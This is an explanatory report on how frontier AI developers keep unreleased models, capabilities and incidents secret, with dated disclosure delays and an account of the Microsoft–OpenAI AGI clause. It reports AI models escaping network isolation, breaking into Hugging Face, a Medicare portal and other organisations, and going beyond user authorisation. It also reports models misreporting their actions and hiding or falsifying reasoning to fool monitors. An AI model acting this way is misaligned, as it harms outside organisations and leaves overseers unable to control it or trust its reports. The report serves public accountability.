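# Corporate secrecy about advanced AI systems and the control of a possible AGI by one company

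## What can a company keep secret about an AI system, and from whom?

A handful of private companies, called frontier developers by researchers and in some laws, build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, computer code and images and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Most people first encounter a model when the company starts selling it. By then the company's staff may have worked with it for months, and they may already have a stronger one.

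Several of these companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in its loosest sense means an AI system about as capable as people at most intellectual work. If one of them succeeds, its employees will know first, and its managers will choose whom to tell and when. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that develop them. They think companies will probably keep a growing number of these systems for internal use only, possibly permanently.

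### From training to release

To train a model, a developer runs data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. During training, outsiders can perhaps see the building, the power supply and the chip orders, but very little else. Companies have a commercial reason to keep other details secret. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that even figures on how a developer divides its computing power could alert competitors to a new training run long before the model's release.

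Staff then measure how well the model reasons and codes, check whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and train it further so that it refuses such requests. Many frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. Outsiders can read the policy, but the company usually keeps the test results private until it announces the model, if it ever does. In January 2025 the evaluation organisation METR objected in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that many of these frameworks centred on tests before *public* release, which may be run after staff have begun to use the model.

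Internal deployment means a developer's use of its own system for its own work, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. Writers disagree about whether the term still applies once customers can use the system. Stix and colleagues count a system only while the organisation developing it is the only one that can use it. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as researching new models, generating training data or maintaining training infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. The difference matters because, under the narrower definition, a model that writes code for its successor stops being internally deployed on the day it goes on sale.

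The model that staff use may also differ from the one customers later get. Researchers often work with a "helpful-only" model, which complies with every request, including harmful ones. An internal model could also have permission to change the company's own code. Stix and colleagues admit that much of their account is speculative because outsiders cannot see how companies use their models internally. They quote the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments."

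Information that gets out tends to come from the companies' own remarks or from staff who talk to reporters. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources and reported that the gap between what these models can do and what people can control was widening. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* adds that the same sources described a debate over whether to keep future models for internal use only. In the replies that Yeni Şafak relays, the companies discuss safety rules and do not deny that such models exist.

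An announcement is a developer's public statement that a system exists or has reached some level of ability. A release makes the system available outside the company, either to chosen partners (a restricted release) or to customers in general. The two often happen on the same day, along with the publication of a system card, the document in which the developer reports the model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. When an announcement comes first, outsiders have only the developer's claim until a release lets them test the system.

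Companies sometimes announce a model well before they release it. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its model Mythos, and reported a significant leap in its hacking ability, while the model was still unreleased. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a claim his audience had no way to check when he told a conference on 1 December 2026 that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe (*AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, Business Standard, 2026).

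In the autumn of 2026, some users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, found the label gpt-6.2-astra in their usage statistics, though OpenAI had announced no such model. One user's page listed 19.8% of a week's requests under that label. Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới* collected this and similar traces, none of which the companies had confirmed. One supposed find, a set of files that someone presented as a test copy of Anthropic's next Mythos model, turned out to be fake. If the Codex label did refer to a new model, as users thought, some customers were using an unannounced model without having chosen it.

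Even after a general release, a company can keep much about an AI system secret from its customers. Customers send requests to the company's computers and get answers, so they can measure what the model does. They don't get a copy of the model unless the company publishes the weights, and they learn little from using the product about the training data or what the staff do with their own version.

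### Six kinds of secret and five audiences

A company can conceal that an AI system exists, or disclose the system but conceal what it can do or how the company built it. It can also keep the weights secret, for the obvious safety reason that a stolen copy would work as well for the thief as for the owner. Secrecy about how the company uses the system internally, and about what has gone wrong with it, is easier to overlook.

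Nobody can work out from a company's product how it uses AI internally or what failures have occurred there. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose, among other things, whether internal models run for seconds or days without a person steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 November 2026 that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model got past the barriers that isolated it from the network.

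Companies also choose whom to tell. Governments can learn things that the public does not, through voluntary testing and through laws such as California's SB 53, which requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety evidence, see what their agreement with the company allows, which can be a lot. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

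Investors in a private company depend largely on the disclosures they can negotiate. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors more. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, according to a passing mention in Kiến Thức. Even a company's board and staff do not necessarily know everything. Access to a model or an incident report may be limited to a small team, and a board has trouble supervising what managers do not tell it about.

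The table below shows roughly what a company can usually keep secret, and from whom, in late 2026 about a model it has trained and is using but has not released. Companies differ, and the investor column is the least certain because private companies publish little of what they tell shareholders.

| | Public | Governments | Third-party evaluators | Investors | Board and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
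| That it exists | From the announcement, or a leak | Earlier, where a law or agreement provides for it | When the company asks for a test | When the company chooses | Staff by project; the board if managers report it |
| What it can do | Scores the company picks | Own tests, if the company gives access | Own tests, within the agreed access | The company's claims | Full results for the teams concerned |
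| How the company made it | An outline at most | Little | Selected documents | Cost more than method | Research staff |
| Its weights | No | Rarely | Rarely | No | A small number of staff |
| How the company uses it | General remarks | Risk summaries in some places, such as California | Selected documents and answers to questions | Claims about productivity | Staff who work with it |
| What has gone wrong | What the company or the press reveals | Incidents that a law covers | What a review turns up | Serious business risks, once shares go on public sale | Staff on the spot; the board if managers report it |

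The table has no column for competitors because they have no particular claim to the information, although companies aim much of their secrecy at them. Keeping competitors uninformed still has a drawback. In an essay for ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, OpenAI wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

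### What counts as AGI

Whether a company is hiding an AGI depends partly on the definition of AGI, which the company has some freedom to choose. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or economic value.

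*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Drawing on the psychology of human intelligence, it divides cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

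Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, at 57%, well short of AGI by their definition. It earned all ten points for mathematics but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. A few months later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current language models already are AGI. They start from the informal idea of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and they judge by behaviour. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they count gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving as evidence for AGI, and they don't rule it out because of errors that people also make. Their conclusion covers current models as a class, which on any natural reading includes GPT-5, then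 half a year old, so the same model counts as AGI under their definition but not under that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous. Chen and colleagues hold that "intelligence does not require autonomy" and compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered when asked. A reader quotes the passage in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A system like the oracle is not highly autonomous, so it would not meet the charter's definition however good its answers were.

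Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that the *Nature* comment's conclusion depends on redefining what AGI has historically meant (he is also one of the many co-authors of the Hendrycks definition). Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and found that current systems would qualify as AGI only under the family based on task performance. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the result is closer to a worked illustration than a measurement. GPT-5 is an old model by now, and its successors would presumably score higher, but that would not settle what a test for AGI should measure.

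All these people could at least argue over models that outsiders had used. Outsiders could also test GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the model's launch in September 2026 with "Welcome to the AGI era". The benchmark organisation ARC Prize published its own test results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and declined to call the model AGI. With an unreleased model, the company can both choose the definition of AGI and hold nearly all the evidence about whether the model meets it.

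### Why an unreleased model is not an ordinary trade secret

The law protects many company secrets, such as a drinks maker's recipe. If the drink is harmful, the harm comes from a product that an inspector can buy and analyse. METR argues that a powerful AI model can do damage before it has any customers: thieves may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals its developers never intended. The people harmed may have no dealings with the company. A developer that works in secret and announces a model only on release therefore exposes them to risk, in METR's words, "without the public's knowledge or consent". METR prefers to compare AI development with research on dangerous pathogens, where strict security rules apply long before anyone has a product to sell.

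METR wrote in early 2025 about what could happen. Anthropic has since accepted at least part of METR's premise. It told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

A recipe also gives its owner a fairly narrow advantage, whereas a general-purpose AI system might help with almost anything. OpenAI's charter promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and in September 2026 Altman warned of power concentrating in a single person or company, according to The Free Press Journal. Outsiders can judge roughly whether OpenAI keeps that promise with a product on sale. If it hasn't disclosed that a model exists, only the people who made the promise and the colleagues they tell can judge, which makes it hard for anyone else to hold the company accountable.

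A company can have safety and security reasons to withhold some information about its AI systems. METR accepts that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret provides some security, and OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it publishes. Charnock and colleagues propose varying disclosure by audience. A developer would first tell auditors and regulators which family of models an internal system belongs to, then tell the public after a short delay. Details that could help a competitor or an attacker would go only to regulators, or to outside reviewers who had signed confidentiality agreements.

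## How long do companies hold back systems and incidents?

Anthropic's staff had been using a model called Claude Mythos Preview for 30 days when a data leak revealed that it existed. Few delays can be dated this exactly, because the public never learns when staff started using most unreleased models. Delays in disclosing incidents are even harder to measure, because a company may take weeks to notice that one of its models has broken into something, and it isn't withholding the incident during that time.

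### Claude Mythos Preview

The starting date comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own computer systems. For the first time, the company therefore held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. An early version passed the review, and staff could use it from 24 February 2026.

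The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left descriptions of it, including a draft blog post that gave its name, in a data store that anyone could search. A spokesperson then confirmed the model, called it "a step change" in performance and said that some customers were already trying it, so those customers evidently knew about it before the public did. Anthropic had already drafted an announcement, so it may have planned to reveal the model soon, but after the leak its managers could no longer choose the date.

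The restricted release came on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. In tests, the model had found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without help. Anthropic therefore gave access only to a small number of partners, including organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Outside testers, including government bodies, had examined the model before the system card appeared, so the 42-day delay applied to the public but not to every outsider.

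Ordinary customers waited longer for a model of Mythos Preview's class. The first on general release was Claude Fable 5, whose system card Anthropic published on 9 June, 105 days after the first internal use of Mythos Preview. The same card covers Claude Mythos 5, which was for trusted partners, and Anthropic (2026) describes the two as configurations of a single new model. Anthropic had decided not to put Mythos Preview itself on general sale, so the 105 days measure the public's wait for a comparable model.

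All three figures depend on where the count starts. Staff received an early version on 24 February, and most of the tests in the April system card used a later one. The delay would be shorter if counted from the finished model and longer if counted from the first signs of unusual ability, which appeared during training.

In the meantime, Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development, according to company statements cited by Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic estimated that the model made them four times as productive on average. It nevertheless concluded that Mythos did not reach the company's threshold for automated research, which is the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one, though it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model.

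The published safety analysis lagged behind too. Anthropic's safety framework requires regular public reports on risk, and an extra discussion when the company *releases* a significantly more capable model. Until 7 April, the most capable model in Anthropic's latest risk report was Claude Opus 4.6, although the company's staff had been using a more capable one for six weeks.

Anthropic said it restricted the release for safety reasons, though a footnote in the system card adds that its safety framework did not require this. The decision may have had several motives. iPress.ua, relaying a Bloomberg report, points out that Mythos was large and expensive to run at a time when Anthropic could hardly meet demand for its existing products. A restricted release also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on Mythos's answers (distillation). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the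 Trump administration, expected companies to keep their best models from the public more often because of a mix of computing limits, economics, competitive advantage and safety. No one can tell from the length of a delay how much each of these factors contributed.

### Models that the public knows by their mathematics

Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published mathematics produced with models that nobody outside the company could use. Outsiders learn that such a model exists and see one impressive sample of what it can do.

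Anthropic's first example concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is about the points where a particular function equals zero, and it holds that all such points that carry information about the primes lie on a single line. In August, Anthropic credited "an unreleased research version of Claude" with a proof that at least 67.2% of them do, up from the 41.6% that earlier mathematicians had reached. An employee who was not a mathematician had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas without success, then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and arrived at the partial result.

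Anthropic was open about nearly everything except the model. It published the paper, a version of the proof that a computer can check, and transcripts of the sessions, and two outside experts looked at the paper at short notice. But it called the model a "research version", which is not a product name, so customers would have had no easy way to tell if Anthropic later sold the same model under another name.

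Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. Both judgements were reasonable. Anthropic last updated its post on 13 August, and 99 days later one of its employees published a full proof using a different method.

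In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, citing The Guardian, reports that a non-public version of OpenAI's tools did the work, using 10,000 AI systems at a cost of $15 million. OpenAI said it took up the problem after hearing that rival researchers were close to a solution, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If so, competition strongly influenced when the public learned what the model could do.

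On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). Many came with proofs that a computer could check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Mills was still describing the model as unreleased on 24 November, so the wait for access was at least 49 days. It is not known how long staff had the model before OpenAI first mentioned its results. The September announcement shows only that the model existed by then.

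### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the full Riemann Hypothesis for about six weeks with an internal version of Claude. He says he found the proof late on 15 November 2026 (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He published it on his own website five days later.

In between, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* reports that Alpöge messaged the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about "my ability to announce", and published the day after the share sale, which raised $81 billion. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that "there was a constraint to respect" and that the company's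 leadership agreed with him on how to proceed. He called the timing "horrible", did not explain it, and said that a cynical reading would be false. Securities rules restrict what a company may say around a share sale, so the constraint may have been legal. Whatever the constraint was, Anthropic's chief executive knew about the proof while people who bought shares on the first day did not.

Mathematicians have checked the proof remarkably quickly. Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language in which the author spells out every step so that a program can test whether each follows from the ones before. His code ran to 17 million lines, which a computer could process but no one could read in a day.

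A successful run in Lean confirms that an argument proves the statement written in the file, but that statement might differ subtly from the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers checked for such a difference. Number theorists had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and the volunteers used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines and got the same result. Several checking programs, some written by unconnected groups and in different programming languages, then accepted an exported copy of the proof. Malicious code hidden in the original files could not run from that copy.

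On 21 November, one day after publication, the two communities certified the proof as correct. *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, by Eisenstadt and Metz, reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also verified it on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications by professional mathematicians. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge says his method also proves a more general version.

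Understanding the proof will take much longer. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said no human yet fully understands the argument, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). Alpöge admits he hasn't mastered all of the mathematics around it. By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its rules require publication and then at least two years of scrutiny.

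None of these checks tested the model. A Lean certificate is valid no matter who found the steps, so the claim that Claude did the decisive part rests on Alpöge's account. His account is believable, partly because he gives away so much of the credit, but outsiders can't repeat the work without access to the model. They also can't tell from one proof how often the model fails or what else it can do.

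### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan because of its own safety tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model sometimes continued a task without asking permission when it should have, tried to use outside tools when that was unsafe, and did not always tell users accurately what it had done.

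Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported back to users. Jain said that a model that gives up when a task gets hard is not much use, but training it to persist can make it exceed what the user allowed. The model improved on its predecessor in some areas but did worse on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Journal's article did not identify those evaluations.

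Most of what outsiders know about GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore a short list of faults that OpenAI chose to describe. They don't know when it was first used internally, and it has no release date to count back from. They also can't tell from the decision not to release it whether staff kept using it. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models that go to users, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). A model could presumably miss that bar and still be good enough, in the company's view, for internal use.

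### What employees told Axios

The unnamed sources in Mills's article of 24 November said that Anthropic and OpenAI each had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. They said that in internal tests, the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or produced a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

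Mills writes in the article that neither company yet has an internal model that far surpasses people in virtually every field. A model could fall short of that standard and still count as AGI under the looser definitions.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements which could slow its releases. Anthropic said that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* observes that the article gives no specific answer from executives to the employees' fear that executives would put profit before safety.

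The story draws on more than two dozen people, a large number for this kind of reporting, and their accounts fit events already on the public record. OpenAI had shelved a model for misreporting its own actions, and Alpöge had used an internal Claude model to prove a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove for over 150 years. Both companies therefore very likely have considerably stronger models than they sell, and staff who are arguing seriously about what to do with them.

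The account is much weaker evidence of how large the gap is and how many employees are worried. Mills describes the sources as familiar with the internal debates, and some of them were outside the companies. Readers can't tell how many had run the tests and how many had heard about them from a colleague. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so "many employees" could mean a majority or a vocal minority. The article gives no test score for "far more powerful" and no date for when staff first had the models, so readers can't use it to work out the delay in days.

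An unnamed source can't answer questions in public. After the article appeared, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly. The account is good evidence that something is going on, but it will remain poor evidence of the extent until some of the employees testify or publish documents.

### Incidents

Mills also attributes some of the year's worst safety incidents to unreleased models, including the attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face told the public on 16 July. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August.

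OpenAI's involvement was public by 18 August at the latest, when Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules because of the attack. That was 29 days after OpenAI had identified its agents. The company's full report came out on 26 August, 37 days after the identification and on the same day as reports from outside investigators.

In the other cases with long delays, there was no outside company like Hugging Face to raise the alarm. An OpenAI model got into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. The public could know by 29 September, when an article by Rai mentioned the access to an Australian health database. Some of the 84 days may have passed before anyone at OpenAI realised what had happened, so 84 days is the longest the company could have kept the government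 waiting.

The same caution applies to Anthropic. On 30 July the company itself disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that went back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Since only the month of the earliest test is available, the delay for that test is between 91 and 120 days. The disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in to its own systems.

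Google had a breach in May and confirmed it in September, between 93 and 152 days later, after the press had reported it. Google is the only developer in this group whose incident the press reported before the company disclosed it, and its delay may well be the longest.

OpenAI was far quicker to disclose that a research model had escaped its network isolation on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes, they stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, and OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September. The company said the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so it had at least two unreleased models that month.

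In this small group of cases, the public heard within days when the victim noticed the attack or the developer's own monitoring caught the problem at once. The other cases took about three months or more. The September incident also followed two months of bad publicity, so OpenAI had good reason to be seen disclosing quickly. Laws in some places now set deadlines for reporting certain incidents, but the time limit generally can't start until the developer knows it has something to report.

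### Secrets that have not come out

All these delays involve secrets that eventually came out. This excludes any model that a company has used for a year and never mentioned, and any breach that no one has noticed. The known delays are therefore a poor guide to the typical one. Suppose a company trained ten models, announced five within two months and said nothing about the rest. An outsider who averaged the known delays would conclude that the company announces its models within two months, although half were still secret.

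The bias probably makes companies look more open than they are, but it can also make them look less open. Reporters are more interested in a breach that a company kept secret for three months than in one it disclosed the next day, so long delays may attract more coverage once they are known. A company that searches its old records and publishes what it finds will also look worse than one that never searches. Rai reports that OpenAI has said its review of what its newer models did during testing could uncover more incidents.

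For the same reason, we can't conclude much from the fact that the dated cases involve only three American developers. Other developers may have had no incidents, may not have looked for any, or may have had incidents that nobody has disclosed.

The table gives the delays in calendar days. Where only the month is known, it gives the shortest and longest possible figure.

| Case | Counted from | Counted to | Days | Who made it public first |
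|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: existence | First internal use, 24 February | Press report, 26 March | 30 | Fortune, after a data leak |
| Mythos Preview: restricted release | First internal use, 24 February | Release to partners, 7 April | 42 | Anthropic |
| Mythos class: general release | First internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February | Fable 5, 9 June | 105 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's mathematics model: access | 722 manuscripts, 6 October | Still unreleased, 24 November | At least 49 | OpenAI |
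| GPT-6.1 Astra | First internal use, date unknown | No release date | Unknown | The Wall Street Journal reported the shelving |
| Riemann proof | Discovery, 15 November | Publication, 20 November | 5 | Alpöge |
| Hugging Face attack: the event | End of attack, 13 July | Victim's disclosure, 16 July | 3 | Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face attack: OpenAI's full account | OpenAI identifies its agents, 20 July | Technical report, 26 August | 37 (role public within 29) | OpenAI, for the full account |
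| Australian Medicare portal | Access, 18 June | Government learns of it, 10 September | 84 | Unclear; in the press by 29 September |
| Anthropic's test breaches | Earliest test, April | Disclosure, 30 July | 91–120 | Anthropic |
| Google's breach | May | Confirmation, September | 93–152 | The press |
| OpenAI's research model | Event and first alert, 20 September | Disclosure, 25 September | 5 | OpenAI |

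## Who decides that a system is AGI?

No major AI law makes anyone responsible for deciding whether a system is AGI. A company can choose whether to use the word, just as it chooses when to reveal a model. From July 2019 to April 2026, however, a great deal of money depended on whether a system was AGI, under a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. During those years, the companies changed the criteria for AGI, who would decide whether a system met them, and what depended on that decision. They told the public only part of this.

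### The clause in the Microsoft contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. OpenAI (2019) therefore planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI would keep any AGI it built. It described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

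The announcement stated that Microsoft's rights would end at AGI, but not who would decide that OpenAI had reached it. According to the newsletter enlightenedspectator, the decision belonged to whichever board controlled OpenAI at the time. OpenAI published no procedure for challenging the decision, so Microsoft would presumably have had to go to court.

Microsoft later got better protection through an undisclosed 2023 agreement, which The Information reported in December 2024 (cited in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The figure came from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The public had only the charter's definition, which doesn't mention profit.

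The reported profit test was based on a system's *ability* to generate profits. Although this sounds easier to apply than a test of intelligence, someone would still have had to forecast what a system could earn. A popular entertainment product might also pass the test while a brilliant scientific system with few customers failed. The test clearly benefited Microsoft, which would keep its rights until OpenAI's technology could repay it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive without warning Microsoft. If the profit test was already in force, the board could not have ended Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI just as suddenly.

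The public got a much fuller account on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft restructured their partnership. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). After verification, OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran until 2030. AGI would also end Microsoft's exclusive right to offer access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service.

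Microsoft had less to lose from AGI than before. It kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI, and it owned about 27% of the company, a stake worth around $135 billion. It could also now pursue AGI without OpenAI.

The research rights covered models that OpenAI intended only for internal deployment or research, so on paper one outside company had a claim to systems the public might never hear about. It would have lost that claim once the panel agreed that OpenAI had reached AGI, when outsiders would have most wanted someone other than OpenAI to have it.

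The panel could have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, a real risk because a declaration would have saved it money. It offered little or no protection against a late declaration, because under the published terms the experts had nothing to verify until OpenAI made a claim. The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members or whether the members could examine an unreleased model. The Decoder also found it odd to make billions of dollars depend on AGI when Altman had called it "not a super useful term" that August. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had played it down as well.

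On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that new investments in OpenAI had not affected their partnership. The contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether a system meets it were unchanged, according to OpenAI (2026). The companies still did not publish the definition, so the public could not tell whether the reported $100 billion test still applied.

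Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced another amendment, in a statement that does not contain the word AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence for models and products until 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider.

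Willison concluded that the clause was dead, and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the phrase about technology progress the same way. Microsoft no longer had to worry that a declaration of AGI would end OpenAI's payments to it. OpenAI got a limit on what it owed and more freedom to sell. But the companies had dropped the only known arrangement that required independent experts to check a developer's claim to have AGI. Neither company explained what became of Microsoft's rights to research methods and internal models.

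### Amazon's undisclosed milestone

AGI may have figured in a second contract. In February 2026, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that Amazon would pay part of its $50 billion investment at once, and that the rest could depend on OpenAI either selling shares to the public or reaching AGI. They cited three people involved in the negotiations. When the companies announced the deal two days later, Amazon said only that the remaining $35 billion would follow "when certain conditions are met". Amazon's filing with the American securities regulator referred to milestones, but GeekWire found that the public copy left out their definition.

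Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that AGI was not the hidden milestone. His answer leaves some doubt, because he denied only deals that would stop at AGI, while the press had described one in which reaching AGI would trigger a payment.

By 31 July Amazon had paid the full amount, although OpenAI had not yet listed its shares. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) notes that Amazon did not identify the milestones that released the money. The agreement let Amazon buy the remaining shares whenever it chose, so it may have decided to pay early, and the payment does not show that OpenAI had secretly reached AGI.

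### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 129 days after the April amendment. At the press briefing, Brockman called the model a "generational leap" and suggested that people might later see it as the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces and that it was reasonable to call Astra the first AGI.

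When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted by Siegler. His answer confirmed what Willison and others had worked out from the April announcement. If he had made the same remarks in March, lawyers might well have argued about whether OpenAI's president had started the verification process.

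OpenAI was more careful in writing. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, it called Astra the most intelligent model in the world but used "AGI" only in the names of tests. Around the same time, Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast *Sources*, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Someone can consider a term badly defined and still think a system deserves it, but OpenAI got headlines about AGI without committing itself to a definition that anyone could test.

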